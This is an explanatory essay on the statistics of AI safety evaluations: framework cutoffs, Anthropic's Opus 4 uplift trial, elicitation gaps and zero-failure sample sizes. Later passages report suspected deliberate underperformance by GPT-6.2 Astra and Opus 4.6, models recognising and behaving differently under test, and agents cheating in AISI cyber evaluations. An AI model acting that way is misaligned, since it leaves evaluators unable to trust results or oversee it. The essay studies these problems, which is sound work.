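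Alabama proposed several of these methods on appeal, when all five scores were already known, whereas a laboratory and its customer would have chosen one before the first test. The Court has still not resolved whether and how states may consider multiple scores, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cruel and Unusual Punishments Clause’s Ban on Executing the Intellectually Disabled*, so in the next case the method may again be chosen after the scores are known.

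## How have AI safety frameworks decided about models that scored near a cutoff?

A testing laboratory usually applies limits set by law or contract, but AI developers set their own limits, run most of the tests themselves and decide what to do about the results. They publish their rules in safety frameworks such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

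### From a threat to a safeguard

A safety framework links a test score to a safeguard in five steps. Anthropic went through all five for biological weapons before releasing Claude Opus 4 and a less capable model, Claude Sonnet 4, in May 2025.

1. Threat model: the developer describes who might cause harm and how. Anthropic was concerned about people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, who might use a model to get through the many difficult steps of making a weapon.
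2. Capability threshold: the developer states in words how much ability would make the threat serious. Anthropic's threshold was the ability to "significantly help" such people make or obtain a weapon and use it.
3. Proxy test: nobody can test the threat directly, so the developer measures something safer that takes similar abilities. In one of Anthropic's tests, people wrote plans for experts to grade.
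4. Cutoff: the developer chooses the score at which it would start to worry.
5. Decision: the developer compares the score with the cutoff, weighs it with other evidence and chooses the safeguards. Anthropic had to choose between its baseline protections, called ASL-2, and the stronger ASL-3, which make a model harder to steal and block more answers about weapons.

A confidence interval for the score covers random error but not the difference between the test and the real threat, which may be larger. Anthropic calls written plans a much weaker proxy than a real attempt because they leave out hands-on skill, access to materials and persistence. It also says it is unsure how help on a test translates into real-world help.

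### Ruling a danger out and ruling it in

A rule-out evaluation is meant to show that a model is below a capability threshold. It works best if it is easier than the real task, since a model that fails the easier test almost certainly can't do the real task. A high score on an easy test is harder to interpret. A rule-in evaluation is meant to show that the model has reached the threshold, so it must be at least as hard as the real task.

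A developer can rule a danger out only if the score's whole confidence interval lies below a low cutoff, and can rule it in only if the whole interval lies above a high one. For a pair of long virology tasks, Anthropic treated a score below 50% as ruling the danger out, a score above 80% as ruling it in, and anything between as requiring more evaluation.

A framework also has to specify which safeguards apply while the result is inconclusive. Under Anthropic's policy in 2025, a model got the stronger safeguards if it had reached the threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that the model was "sufficiently far below" the threshold. This resembles the guarded acceptance that laboratories use, because a model had to be below the limit by a margin to pass. But the policy didn't define "sufficiently far" with a number, as laboratories do when they give the width of a guard band, so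 an outsider couldn't work out the verdict from the score.

### The Claude Opus 4 trial

In the trial, a group of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, using only the internet. Other groups of that size could also use a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. Anthropic calculated each model's "uplift" by dividing the average score with that model by the average score without one.

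| Group | Average score | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | – |
| With Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 |
| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 |

Anthropic had decided that an uplift of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 or more would add significant risk. With a baseline of 25%, an uplift of 2.8 corresponds to an average score of 70%, and the Opus 4 group scored 7 points below that. Under simple acceptance, the model would have passed. Anthropic instead judged the result so close to the cutoff that it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold, and it released Opus 4 with the ASL-3 safeguards. It kept Sonnet 4 at ASL-2.

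### What the "±" could mean

Anthropic does not define the "±", which could be the standard deviation of individual scores, half the width of a 95% interval, or a standard error. The choice makes a large difference to how precise the uplift is. Because uplift is a ratio, it is easiest to calculate its error on a logarithmic scale, where the relative errors of the two averages combine:

SE of ln(uplift) ≈ √( (SE without / 25)² + (SE with / 63)² )

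The 95% interval then runs from the uplift divided by e^(1.96 × SE) to the uplift multiplied by the same factor. The table uses the rounded scores, which give an uplift of 2.52, and assumes nine people per group and no prior information about the model.

| Meaning of "± 13%" | 95% interval for the uplift | Chance that the true uplift is above 2.8 | Chance that it is 5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 1.7 to 3.6 | 29% | 0.01% |
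| Half-width of a 95% interval | 1.4 to 4.4 | 36% | 0.8% |
| Standard error | 0.8 to 7.5 | 43% | 11% |

All three intervals include the 2.8 cutoff, so Anthropic was right that the trial could not rule out an uplift above it. A repeat trial of the same size would have measured an uplift above 2.8 between 34% and 45% of the time.

The standard error is the least likely reading, because individual scores would then have a standard deviation of about 39 points. If scores run from 0 to 100, a group that averages 25% can't have a standard deviation much above 43, and would reach that only if everyone scored either 0 or 100. The other two readings are plausible.

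The verdict on Sonnet 4 depends more on what the "±" means. If it is a standard deviation, the 95% interval is 1.1 to 2.5, which excludes 2.8. If it is a half-width, the interval is 0.9 to 3.0, which includes 2.8, although the chance that the true uplift was above 2.8 is only about 4%. Anthropic also notes that the trial used an earlier version of Sonnet 4 that was probably less capable than the final one, so 1.70 is more likely to be too low than too high.

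Most of the uncertainty about how much Opus 4 helped comes from the internet-only group. An error of 13 points is about half of that group's average score of 25%, but only a fifth of the Opus 4 group's average. The internet-only group therefore accounts for 86% of the variance in the logarithm of the ratio between the two averages, and adding participants to it would have reduced the uncertainty most. If its members happened to be weak at the task, both models would look more helpful than they were, because Anthropic compared both with this group.

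Settling the question would have required a far larger trial. If the true uplift was 2.52, the trial would have needed about 175 people per group to have an 80% chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that the uplift was below 2.8. That is on the most favourable reading of the "±"; if it is a half-width, the trial would have needed about 400 per group.

### Other tests of the same models

Anthropic did not decide on this trial alone, and its other tests pointed in different directions.

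| Test | Cutoff | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology task 1 | Below 50% rules out, above 80% rules in | 83% | 55% |
| Virology task 2 | Below 50% rules out, above 80% rules in | 72% | 63.5% |
| Questions on biological weapons | Better than experts on 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |

Opus 4 exceeded the rule-in cutoff on one virology task, but on the weapons questions both models scored ten answers below the cutoff and one below their predecessor. Anthropic gave the weapons questions little weight because the human grading was unreliable. Another test, a set of virology questions with images, used the experts' average of 22.1% as its cutoff. The previous model had already exceeded that score, so the test could no longer rule anything out.

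Sonnet 4 scored between the rule-out and rule-in cutoffs on both virology tasks. Anthropic pointed out that the scores were below the rule-in cutoff, but ruling out the danger required scores below the rule-out cutoff. The case for leaving Sonnet 4 at ASL-2 therefore depended on other evidence, including its lower uplift and the opinion of Deloitte's experts that it was about as capable as the previous model.

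The chief executive and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer made the decision without a formula for combining these results. They worked from a report that included the highest score any version of each model reached during training. The highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high, as with the top-scoring model among Epstein's 28. In a rule-out evaluation, that error makes stronger safeguards more likely.

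### What outside reviewers made of the decision

In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, written for the research institute Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) reviewed eight companies' biological tests. They concluded that the tests did not provide strong evidence that language models could help amateurs make biological weapons, but that Anthropic was "largely justified" in applying the stronger safeguards. Both conclusions can be true because the tests were mainly useful for ruling the danger out. High scores left the question open, and Anthropic's policy called for stronger safeguards until it was settled.

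They also found the upper cutoff hard to understand. Five times a baseline of 25% is 125%, which is impossible if scores stop at 100%. Anthropic's alternative criterion was a "raw uplift" of 0.8, which would require a score of 105% if it means the difference between the two scores. So if scores stop at 100%, this trial could not have shown a significant added risk, however capable the model was. It could still have failed to rule out the danger, because the lower cutoff of 2.8 was within reach.

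*AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) mainly criticizes companies for rarely saying which results would change their decisions. OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create biological threats, and reported that o3 matched or beat experts on three of four tests, but did not explain why o3 was still below the cutoff. Google DeepMind gave Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores on six multiple-choice tests without saying what score would be concerning. Anthropic published cutoffs but mostly did not explain what they meant or which tests the verdict depended on. Stein-Perlman calls its cutoffs for the uplift trial and the weapons questions "absurd".

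*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) checked the reports on o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro against a reporting standard. None of the three said concretely what would have falsified its conclusions, and only the Gemini 2.5 Pro report gave labelled confidence intervals for its results on the virology questions. Without either piece of information, a reader can't tell whether a score was near the point where the verdict would have changed.

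Anthropic called the safeguards on Opus 4 provisional and said it might remove them if further testing showed that the model was below the threshold. Nearly a year later, it was still applying the same classification to newer models, which makes a false fail on Opus 4 less harmful. If Opus 4 was below the threshold, Anthropic applied the safeguards somewhat before they were necessary and gained practice in running them.

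Later trials also produced results close to a cutoff. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports that uplift in raw protocol scores, a different measure, was 1.82 for Opus 4 and 1.97 for its successor, Opus 4.5, against a pre-registered cutoff of 2. Anthropic then judged the next model, Opus 4.6, slightly less helpful. The figures came from small samples and had no confidence intervals. If the relative error was the same as in the 2025 trial, on its narrowest reading, the interval around 1.97 would run from 1.4 to 2.8. The 0.03 gap between 1.97 and the cutoff would then be too small to be meaningful, and neither the rise to 1.97 nor the later fall would be good evidence of a change in ability.

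### OpenAI's precautionary classifications

OpenAI's framework has two levels, High and Critical. In biology, a model is High if it can give novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. Anterola and colleagues recount that when OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it had no definitive evidence that the model met this description but treated it as High to be cautious. This reasoning is close to Anthropic's for Opus 4, since both companies applied the higher level's safeguards without claiming that the model had reached that level.

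The same question arose at the Critical level in 2026. One way for a model to reach that level in cybersecurity is to find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without human help. On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the unreleased GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*. It paused any internal work on the model that was not done under stricter controls. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI said Astra was its first model at the Critical level. It began releasing the model on 3 September, the date of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

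"Cannot rule out" had different consequences at Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic released Opus 4 with stronger safeguards, while OpenAI restricted work on Astra before anyone outside the company had access. A precaution that begins only at release does not prevent harm during testing or internal use. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes safety reviews before a model moves from research to internal use and again before public release. The company also says it held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. A choice between pass and fail leaves out this option of waiting when a model has not been shown to be safe enough.

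OpenAI's latest classifications date from 17 November 2026. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol are both Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry. Only Astra is High in AI self-improvement, and it is the first model with that classification that OpenAI has released. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a passage in which OpenAI "determined" that the models meet these thresholds, which is firmer wording than OpenAI used for GPT-5.

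As models have become more capable, developers have tested them against higher capability levels. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate sections on tests for High and Critical ability in biology, but only a Critical section for cybersecurity. Once a developer accepts that its models are at one level, a score near that level's cutoff no longer changes the safeguards, and the close decisions are about the next level instead.

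### Why weak elicitation lowers scores

Elicitation is everything a tester does to bring out a model's full ability, such as giving it tools, writing better instructions and allowing it several attempts. A model can do badly because the tester left out a tool or because it gave its answer in the wrong format, and determined users can fix such problems. Weak elicitation therefore makes the measured value too low:

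measured value = true ability − ability the test did not bring out + random error

Suppose a model fails a safety test if it scores 80% or more, and it scores 70% with a standard error of 2 points. The score is five standard errors below the cutoff, so the model looks safe. But if the test failed to elicit 12 points of the model's ability, the true value is 82% and the model should have failed. A larger test would not correct this false pass, because the error is systematic.

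Stein-Perlman collected examples, which he describes as cherry-picked because the public information does not allow a systematic analysis:

- On part of a test of AI research skills, Anthropic measured 0.21 for one of its models. METR had measured 0.51 for the same model, although Anthropic cautions that the scores are not directly comparable.
- Meta reported low scores on some hacking tests. When other researchers repeated them with better elicitation, the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%.
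- Google DeepMind changed its score on an AI research test from about 0.15 to about 0.72 by allowing the model several attempts.

Each of these gaps is much larger than an ordinary standard error. In the Meta case, the model turned out not to be dangerous, so the verdict was right, but the low scores had not been a good reason for it.

The number of attempts matters because a user can try repeatedly and keep the best result. If a model succeeds on 10% of independent attempts, it has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten. The single-attempt score of 10% therefore understates what an attacker who can recognise a success could get from the model by making repeated attempts.

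The format of a test can also hide a difference between models. Reed and colleagues describe virology questions on which o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% when they had to pick one correct answer. When they had to pick every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. A developer that used only the easier, single-answer format would have concluded that o3 was no more capable than o1.

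Safety training can lower a score too, because a refusal usually counts as a wrong answer. In October 2026 OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-6, a version of GPT-6 Astra for approved biology laboratories. It has the same weights, the numbers that determine how a model works, but refuses fewer questions. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), this changed its score on a test of knowledge about biological risks:

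| Model and scoring | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, refusals count as wrong | 63.3% |
| GPT-Rosalind-6, refusals count as wrong | 78.3% |
| GPT-Rosalind-6, refusals count as correct | 85.0% |

GPT-Rosalind-6 scores below or above the indicative 80% cutoff for High depending on how OpenAI counts refusals. Counting them all as correct gives an upper bound on its score, since the model would probably have got some of those questions wrong. If refusals account for the whole 6.7-point difference between the two scores, the model got about 84% of the remaining questions right, which suggests its true ability is above the cutoff. OpenAI keeps the model at High, and with refusals counted as correct, the model exceeds the High cutoffs on three of four tests.

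Stronger elicitation for one model can distort a comparison in the other direction. On the day it released GPT-Rosalind-6, OpenAI lowered a biology score for GPT-6 Astra from 61.6% to 59.2%, because Astra could search the web in that test and the models it was compared with could not.

A newer problem is that models may recognise a test and behave differently in it. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this than GPT-6 Astra and did slightly worse on the high-level biology tests. thezvi worries that it may have underperformed on purpose, and Anterola and colleagues raise the same possibility for Opus 4.6's lower result. A lower score can mean that a model was less able, was unlucky or held back, and asking more questions of the same kind would not show whether it was less able or held back.

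### Alert levels and safety margins

Google DeepMind sets an *alert threshold* below each of its main capability thresholds, which it calls Critical Capability Levels. According to Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the alert threshold is meant to flag that a model may reach the critical level before the next full assessment.

The distance between the two levels, which Google calls a safety buffer, has to allow for AI models improving between assessments as well as for measurement error. A laboratory's guard band doesn't need to allow for change of this kind, because the mercury in a sample of waste water doesn't increase while the laboratory waits to test it again. Suppose the critical level corresponds to 80% on some test, the standard error is 2 points, scores are rising by 2 points a month and the next assessment is four months away. The buffer needs 3.3 points for random error,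 at 95% confidence, and 8 points for progress, so the alert threshold should be at about 69%. The threshold should be lower still if the testing doesn't bring out the model's full ability.

When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google assesses how close it is to the critical level and then draws up a response plan. The model does not automatically get stronger safeguards. If Google judges that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level, the plan may include changing the alert threshold. That is reasonable if the original threshold was too cautious, but it lets the company move the cutoff after seeing the result. Google may also adjust an alert threshold if faster progress makes the buffer between the threshold and the critical level too small.

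The assessment of Google's newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, suggests that the buffer has run out in some areas. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi reports that the summary for the model could not rule out that it had reached various thresholds. Google's safety report is 217 pages long, but thezvi complains that it often gave scores with no way to tell what they meant. Stein-Perlman made much the same complaint about a far shorter report in 2025.

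Developers can sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its rules call for signatories to define measurable levels of risk and to leave a safety margin when they judge whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must allow for improvements to the model after testing, for tests that don't bring out the model's full abilities, and for safeguards that work less well than expected, but the Code does not specify how large it must be.

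A margin also has to be measured from a definite limit, and most frameworks lack one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn partly from aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 34%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, often because it used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without giving them a measurable meaning.

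### Cutoffs on training compute

Some laws avoid having to test a model's ability by setting a cutoff on *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's SB-53, adopted in 2025, defines frontier models as those trained with more than 10²⁶.

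Compute is easier to measure than danger, but developers still have to estimate it. A common approximation for language models is

training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would have used about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the EU's cutoff of 10²⁵. Under its 2025 guidelines, the European Commission accepts any estimation method if the developer believes the result is accurate to within 30%, so the true figure for this model could be anywhere from 6.3 × 10²⁴ to 1.17 × 10²⁵.

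With an error of that size, the borderline zone runs from reported values of about 7.7 × 10²⁴ to 1.43 × 10²⁵. Better records of the training run would reduce the error, but even a perfect count would leave a larger uncertainty about how dangerous a model with that much training is. As training methods improve, the same compute can produce a more capable model, so a fixed compute cutoff corresponds to a higher level of ability each year.

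### One model, different verdicts

Two AI companies could agree on every score and still reach different verdicts, because their frameworks can set different thresholds. Laboratories that use the same limit and decision rule can disagree about a sample only because of measurement error. Anterola and colleagues illustrate the difference with two models from April 2026. OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High in cybersecurity, added safeguards and opened a restricted access programme. Anthropic's Mythos Preview did better on the same simulated attack, and Anterola and colleagues judged that it met OpenAI's definition of High. It triggered no formal step in Anthropic's framework, which no longer had a threshold for cybersecurity.

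Anthropic had still protected against the model's dangers by limiting it to selected partners, but it made that decision outside its framework, and an outsider could not have predicted it from the published rules. SB-53 would not have changed this, because the law penalises a company for breaking its own framework, and Anthropic's framework had no threshold to break.

OpenAI bases its cybersecurity levels on what a model can do, while Google bases its level on how much extra harm would result, which also depends on who can use the model and how well its targets can defend themselves. The same model could therefore be rated High by OpenAI and fall below Google's critical level.

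The biological thresholds are closer in wording, but OpenAI compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021, while Anthropic, when it tested Opus 4, used those available in 2023. If people score 20% with 2021 tools and 25% with 2023 tools, a model that raises the score to 63% has an uplift of 3.15 from the earlier baseline and 2.52 from the later one. With a cutoff of 2.8, the model would be above the cutoff under the first definition and below it under the second, even with no measurement error.

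A threshold can also be worded too vaguely to determine whether a model has crossed it. Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that its threshold for help with novel weapons, read literally, would already cover many models, but that this reading did not match the risk it had in mind. Anthropic has since changed that threshold and the one for automated AI research, according to its *Risk Report* (2026).

Anterola and colleagues propose minimum thresholds for all companies, each with a shared test, and would let companies be stricter. For cybersecurity, a model would trigger stronger safeguards once it could complete an entire simulated attack at a rate distinguishable from zero. They require the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero so that the verdict doesn't depend on one lucky run. But the lower end of the interval they chose, Clopper–Pearson, is above zero whenever there is at least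 one success, so a single run can still decide the verdict.

That may be the right rule for a serious danger, since one complete attack proves that the model can carry one out. But under this rule, a model that has never succeeded passes by default, even if the testers made only a few attempts. For biology, the researchers found no test good enough to support a common minimum. Existing tests were too easy for current models, covered only some of the steps, or were impossible for other companies to repeat.

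## How much testing does it take to show that a failure rate is below a safety limit?

Some safety limits are small rates. For example, a developer might release a model only if it gives harmful answers to fewer than 1 in 1,000 dangerous requests. To check this, the developer sends the model many such requests, counting each request as a trial and each harmful answer as a failure. In a test of dangerous ability, a failure is a trial in which the model succeeds at the dangerous task.

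A safe model may produce no failures, and the usual formula then gives a standard error of zero. The tester can avoid this by calculating the probabilities directly.

### The rule of three

The test starts from the assumption that the model is unsafe, with a true failure rate at or above the limit. The tester then asks how likely it would be to see so few failures. If the chance is 5% or less, the tester rejects the assumption and the model passes. The chance is highest for a model exactly at the limit, so only that case matters:

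chance of no failures in n trials = (1 − limit)ⁿ

A model with a failure rate of exactly 1% has a 37% chance of getting through 100 trials without a failure, so 100 clean trials are weak evidence that a model's failure rate is below 1%. The chance falls below 5% at 299 trials. For a limit of 0.1%, it takes 2,995 clean trials to meet the same 5% threshold.

The same equation gives an upper bound on the failure rate. The highest rate p that n clean trials leave plausible satisfies

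(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n

If n trials produce no failures, the rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at about 3/n. This bound is one-sided, and the upper end of an ordinary two-sided 95% interval is higher, at about 3.7/n. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench* recommends a more general formula that works at any confidence level. At 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6, and showing that the failure rate is below 1% takes 459 trials without a failure.

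Drug safety specialists use the rule of three for side effects that did not appear in a drug's trials. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule can make such a side effect look more common than it is. If none of 300 patients had liver failure, the rule gives an upper bound of 1%, even if the true rate is one in a million. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a "zero events" result to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long.

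### What one failure does to the verdict

Suppose a tester plans 299 trials to test against a 1% limit and sees one failure instead of none. The p-value rises from just under 0.05 to 0.20, the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 1.0% to 1.6%, and the model no longer passes.

This often happens to models that are well within the limit. A model with a true rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the limit, has a 26% chance of at least one failure in 299 trials. Two such tests of the same model would disagree 38% of the time. A longer test can allow a few failures and still keep the chance of passing a model at the limit to 5%:

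| Failures allowed | Trials needed for a 1% limit | Chance that a model at 0.1% passes | Chance that a model at 0.5% passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 74% | 22% |
| 1 | 473 | 92% | 32% |
| 2 | 628 | 97% | 39% |
| 3 | 773 | 99% | 46% |

Doubling the number of trials almost eliminates false fails for the model with a 0.1% failure rate. The model with a 0.5% failure rate is also safe by this standard, but it fails the test more often than it passes, even with 773 trials.

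The tester has to choose a row before starting. Someone who plans 299 trials, sees one failure and then extends the test to 473 trials gives the model a second chance to pass. A model whose failure rate is exactly at the limit would then pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

### Declaring a dangerous ability absent

In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (ICML 2026), Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied this one-sided test to claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability. They argue that current practice readily shows what a model can do but rarely gives rigorous evidence of what it can't. Several widely cited evaluations they checked had too little statistical power to support the accompanying policy claims. For instance, if a model never succeeds in fifty trials, its true success rate could still plausibly be as high as 5.8%.

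A sequential test lets the tester check the result after every trial without raising the error rate. Suppose the limit is 1% and the developer believes the true failure rate is 0.1%. After each trial, the tester updates a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the results so far if the rate is 0.1% divided by their probability if it is 1%. Each trial without a failure multiplies the ratio by about 1.009, and each failure divides it by 10. If the model passes the test when the ratio reaches 18 and fails the test when it drops to about 0.1, a model with a true failure rate of 1% passes about 5% of the time, and a model with a rate of 0.1% fails the test about 10% of the time.

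A model with no failures passes after 320 trials, while a fixed-length test that is at least as reliable takes 473. A single failure adds about 254 trials. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report that testing takes up to 40% fewer trials on average when the ability is truly absent.

Some rules for stopping a test early don't suit rare failures. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has released a tool that stops testing when an estimate is precise or has stopped changing. AISI's *Optimal stopping* reports that the tool cut the number of planned trials by 57% to 97% on public benchmarks. But after 100 trials without a failure, the estimate may look precise, with an interval from 0 to about 3%, even though that interval is too wide to show that the failure rate is below a limit of 0.1%. The tool therefore requires more data when the estimated success rate is below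 1%. *Knowing When to Stop*, the paper behind the tool, explains that rare successes matter most for weak models.

Testing several abilities creates more chances for error. If a model is exactly at the limit for ten independent abilities, a developer using the 5% level has a 40% chance of wrongly declaring at least one absent. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi offer two corrections. The simpler one, Bonferroni's, divides the significance level by the number of tests, so each ability needs a p-value of at most 0.005. With a limit of 1%, that takes 528 clean trials per ability.

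The developer needs the correction if it makes a separate claim about each ability, but not to control the risk of release if the model must pass all ten tests. A model over the limit for even one ability then has at most a 5% chance of release, because it must also pass the test for that ability.

### How much a clean result should change one's mind

A p-value describes how surprising the data would be at the limit, but not how much more likely a safe model would be to produce them. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, therefore compares an elevated failure rate with one half as high. A clean test multiplies the odds in favour of the elevated rate by

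( (1 − elevated rate) / (1 − acceptable rate) )ⁿ

A run of 299 trials without a failure is 0.22 times as likely if the true failure rate is 1% as it is if the rate is 0.5%. If the two rates were equally likely beforehand, there is still an 18% chance that the true rate is 1%, even though the p-value is below 0.05. A model with a 0.5% failure rate would usually have failed at least once too, so the clean result is weak evidence for 0.5% over 1%.

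Kaur calculates how many independent clean trials it takes to reach various standards of evidence:

| Standard | Rate of 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds fall by a factor of 2 | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Chance of a clean result below 5% | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Odds fall by a factor of 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Odds fall by a factor of 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

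The row a developer needs depends on how harmful each of the two errors would be and how likely danger seemed before testing. Seven of the eight public test sets that Kaur examined have at least 299 prompts, and the largest has 2,100. A clean result on one of those seven can therefore be good evidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 100, but is weak evidence that it is below 1 in 1,000. A model with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would get a clean result 59% of the time on AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests.

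Comparing two models takes more testing than checking one against a limit. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in failure rate from 1% to 0.5%, a tester needs about 3,700 prompts for each model.

Kaur assumes that a tester could feasibly run at most 100,000 independent trials. If the elevated rate is below about 1 in 72,000, even that many trials without a failure can't halve the odds. Rates that low can still matter. If people sent a model a million dangerous requests, a rate of 1 in 100,000 would mean about ten harmful answers. Most real rates have not been measured, so Kaur does not claim that any particular danger is this rare. For dangers that are, Kaur argues that developers should rely on other kinds of evidence instead of asking for larger benchmarks.

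By the same calculation, one failure instead of none only about doubles the odds of the elevated rate, however long the test, but it reverses the verdict under a rule that allows no failures. On AdvBench, with rates of 1% and 0.5%, a clean result lowers the odds by a factor of 14, and a single failure still lowers them by a factor of 7, because a model at 1% would have failed about five times. With rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, a clean result multiplies the odds by 0.77 and a single failure multiplies them by 1.54.

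A single failure is much stronger evidence if the question is whether the model can do a dangerous task at all. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) describes a success on such a task as a lower bound on ability, meaning the model can do at least that much. No number of trials without a failure proves that it can't do more.

Skilled testers may need far fewer trials. Kaur gives the example of a team of experts who would get a harmful answer from 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If the team tries once and gets no harmful answer, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of 9. Lowering the odds that much with ordinary prompts would take about 4,400 in a row without a harmful answer, if unsafe models give one on 0.1% of prompts and safe models on 0.05%. In another of Kaur's examples, the team would also succeed against 85% of safe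 models, and one unsuccessful attempt lowers the odds by a factor of only 1.5. Measuring a team's success rate on unsafe models requires trying its method on a model known to be unsafe. Kaur says developers often have such a model but almost never report the result.

The experts' whole campaign counts as one trial, even if it includes a hundred prompts, because each prompt depends on the answers to earlier ones.

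### What a clean result takes for granted

All these sample sizes assume independent trials, but test writers often produce many prompts by rewording a few templates. Suppose 300 prompts come in 12 families of 25, with a correlation of 0.1 between results in the same family. Kaur recommends a beta-binomial model, which lets the failure rate vary between families. Under that model, an AI system with an average failure rate of 1% has about a 23% chance of passing all 300 prompts, compared with 5% if the trials were independent. Lowering that chance to 5% would take about 25 families, or 625 prompts.

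Kaur gives an example from the report on Anthropic's Claude 2, an early language model. Anthropic sampled five answers to each of 328 prompts and flagged four prompts. That gives an interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts that can produce a harmful answer. The share of answers that are harmful matters more to users, but readers can't calculate it because the report doesn't give the number of harmful answers among the 1,640.

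The test prompts also have to resemble what people will send. Kaur compared two sets of harmful requests with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts were about three times as similar to each other as to the queries. Some of this difference is expected, because the real queries were mostly ordinary use and the tests are meant to imitate attacks. Nobody has published a large collection of real attacks to compare the tests with.

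For AI agents, the conditions of use include how much computing power the tester allows. AISI's *More compute, more capability* shows that raising this limit changes both the measured ability and the difficulty of the tasks that agents can solve. A test that finds no failures at a low limit is weak evidence of safety against an attacker with more computing power.

An imperfect scorer changes the calculation in two ways. If it detects only a share s of the failures, the upper bound becomes

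p ≈ 3 / (n × s)

If the scorer catches only 70% of failures (s = 0.7), a 1% limit takes 427 clean trials instead of 299. False alarms can make a safe model appear to fail. If the scorer wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless answers, a model that never fails has only a 5% chance of getting through the 2,995 trials needed for a 0.1% limit without a flag. For limits this low, a person has to check every flagged answer. Agents are harder still to score, because a model may complete a task by cheating. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations.

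A model that behaves differently under test has the same effect as a scorer that misses failures. If the model recognises half of the trials as tests and is always harmless in those, s is 0.5 and the tester needs twice as many trials. If it recognises all of them, no number of trials is enough. Hiding the signs of a test is difficult. AISI tried to conceal an open-source agent's location from it in an isolated environment, but the agent still identified AISI by name.

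### Ten attempts at a simulated network attack

Tests of AI agents often have far fewer trials than any of these calculations require. AISI's "The Last Ones" simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, that AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, reports that Anthropic's model was the first to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the model finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

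With so few runs, the exact Clopper–Pearson interval is a better choice. Its lower end is the success rate that would give a 2.5% chance of a result this high or higher, and its upper end is the success rate that would give a 2.5% chance of a result this low or lower.

| Model | Attempts finished | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, earlier version | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
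| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |

The newer Mythos Preview finished twice as often as GPT-5.5, but Fisher's exact test gives a two-sided p-value of 0.37 for the difference. If the true rates were 60% and 30%, roughly 40 to 50 runs of each model would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

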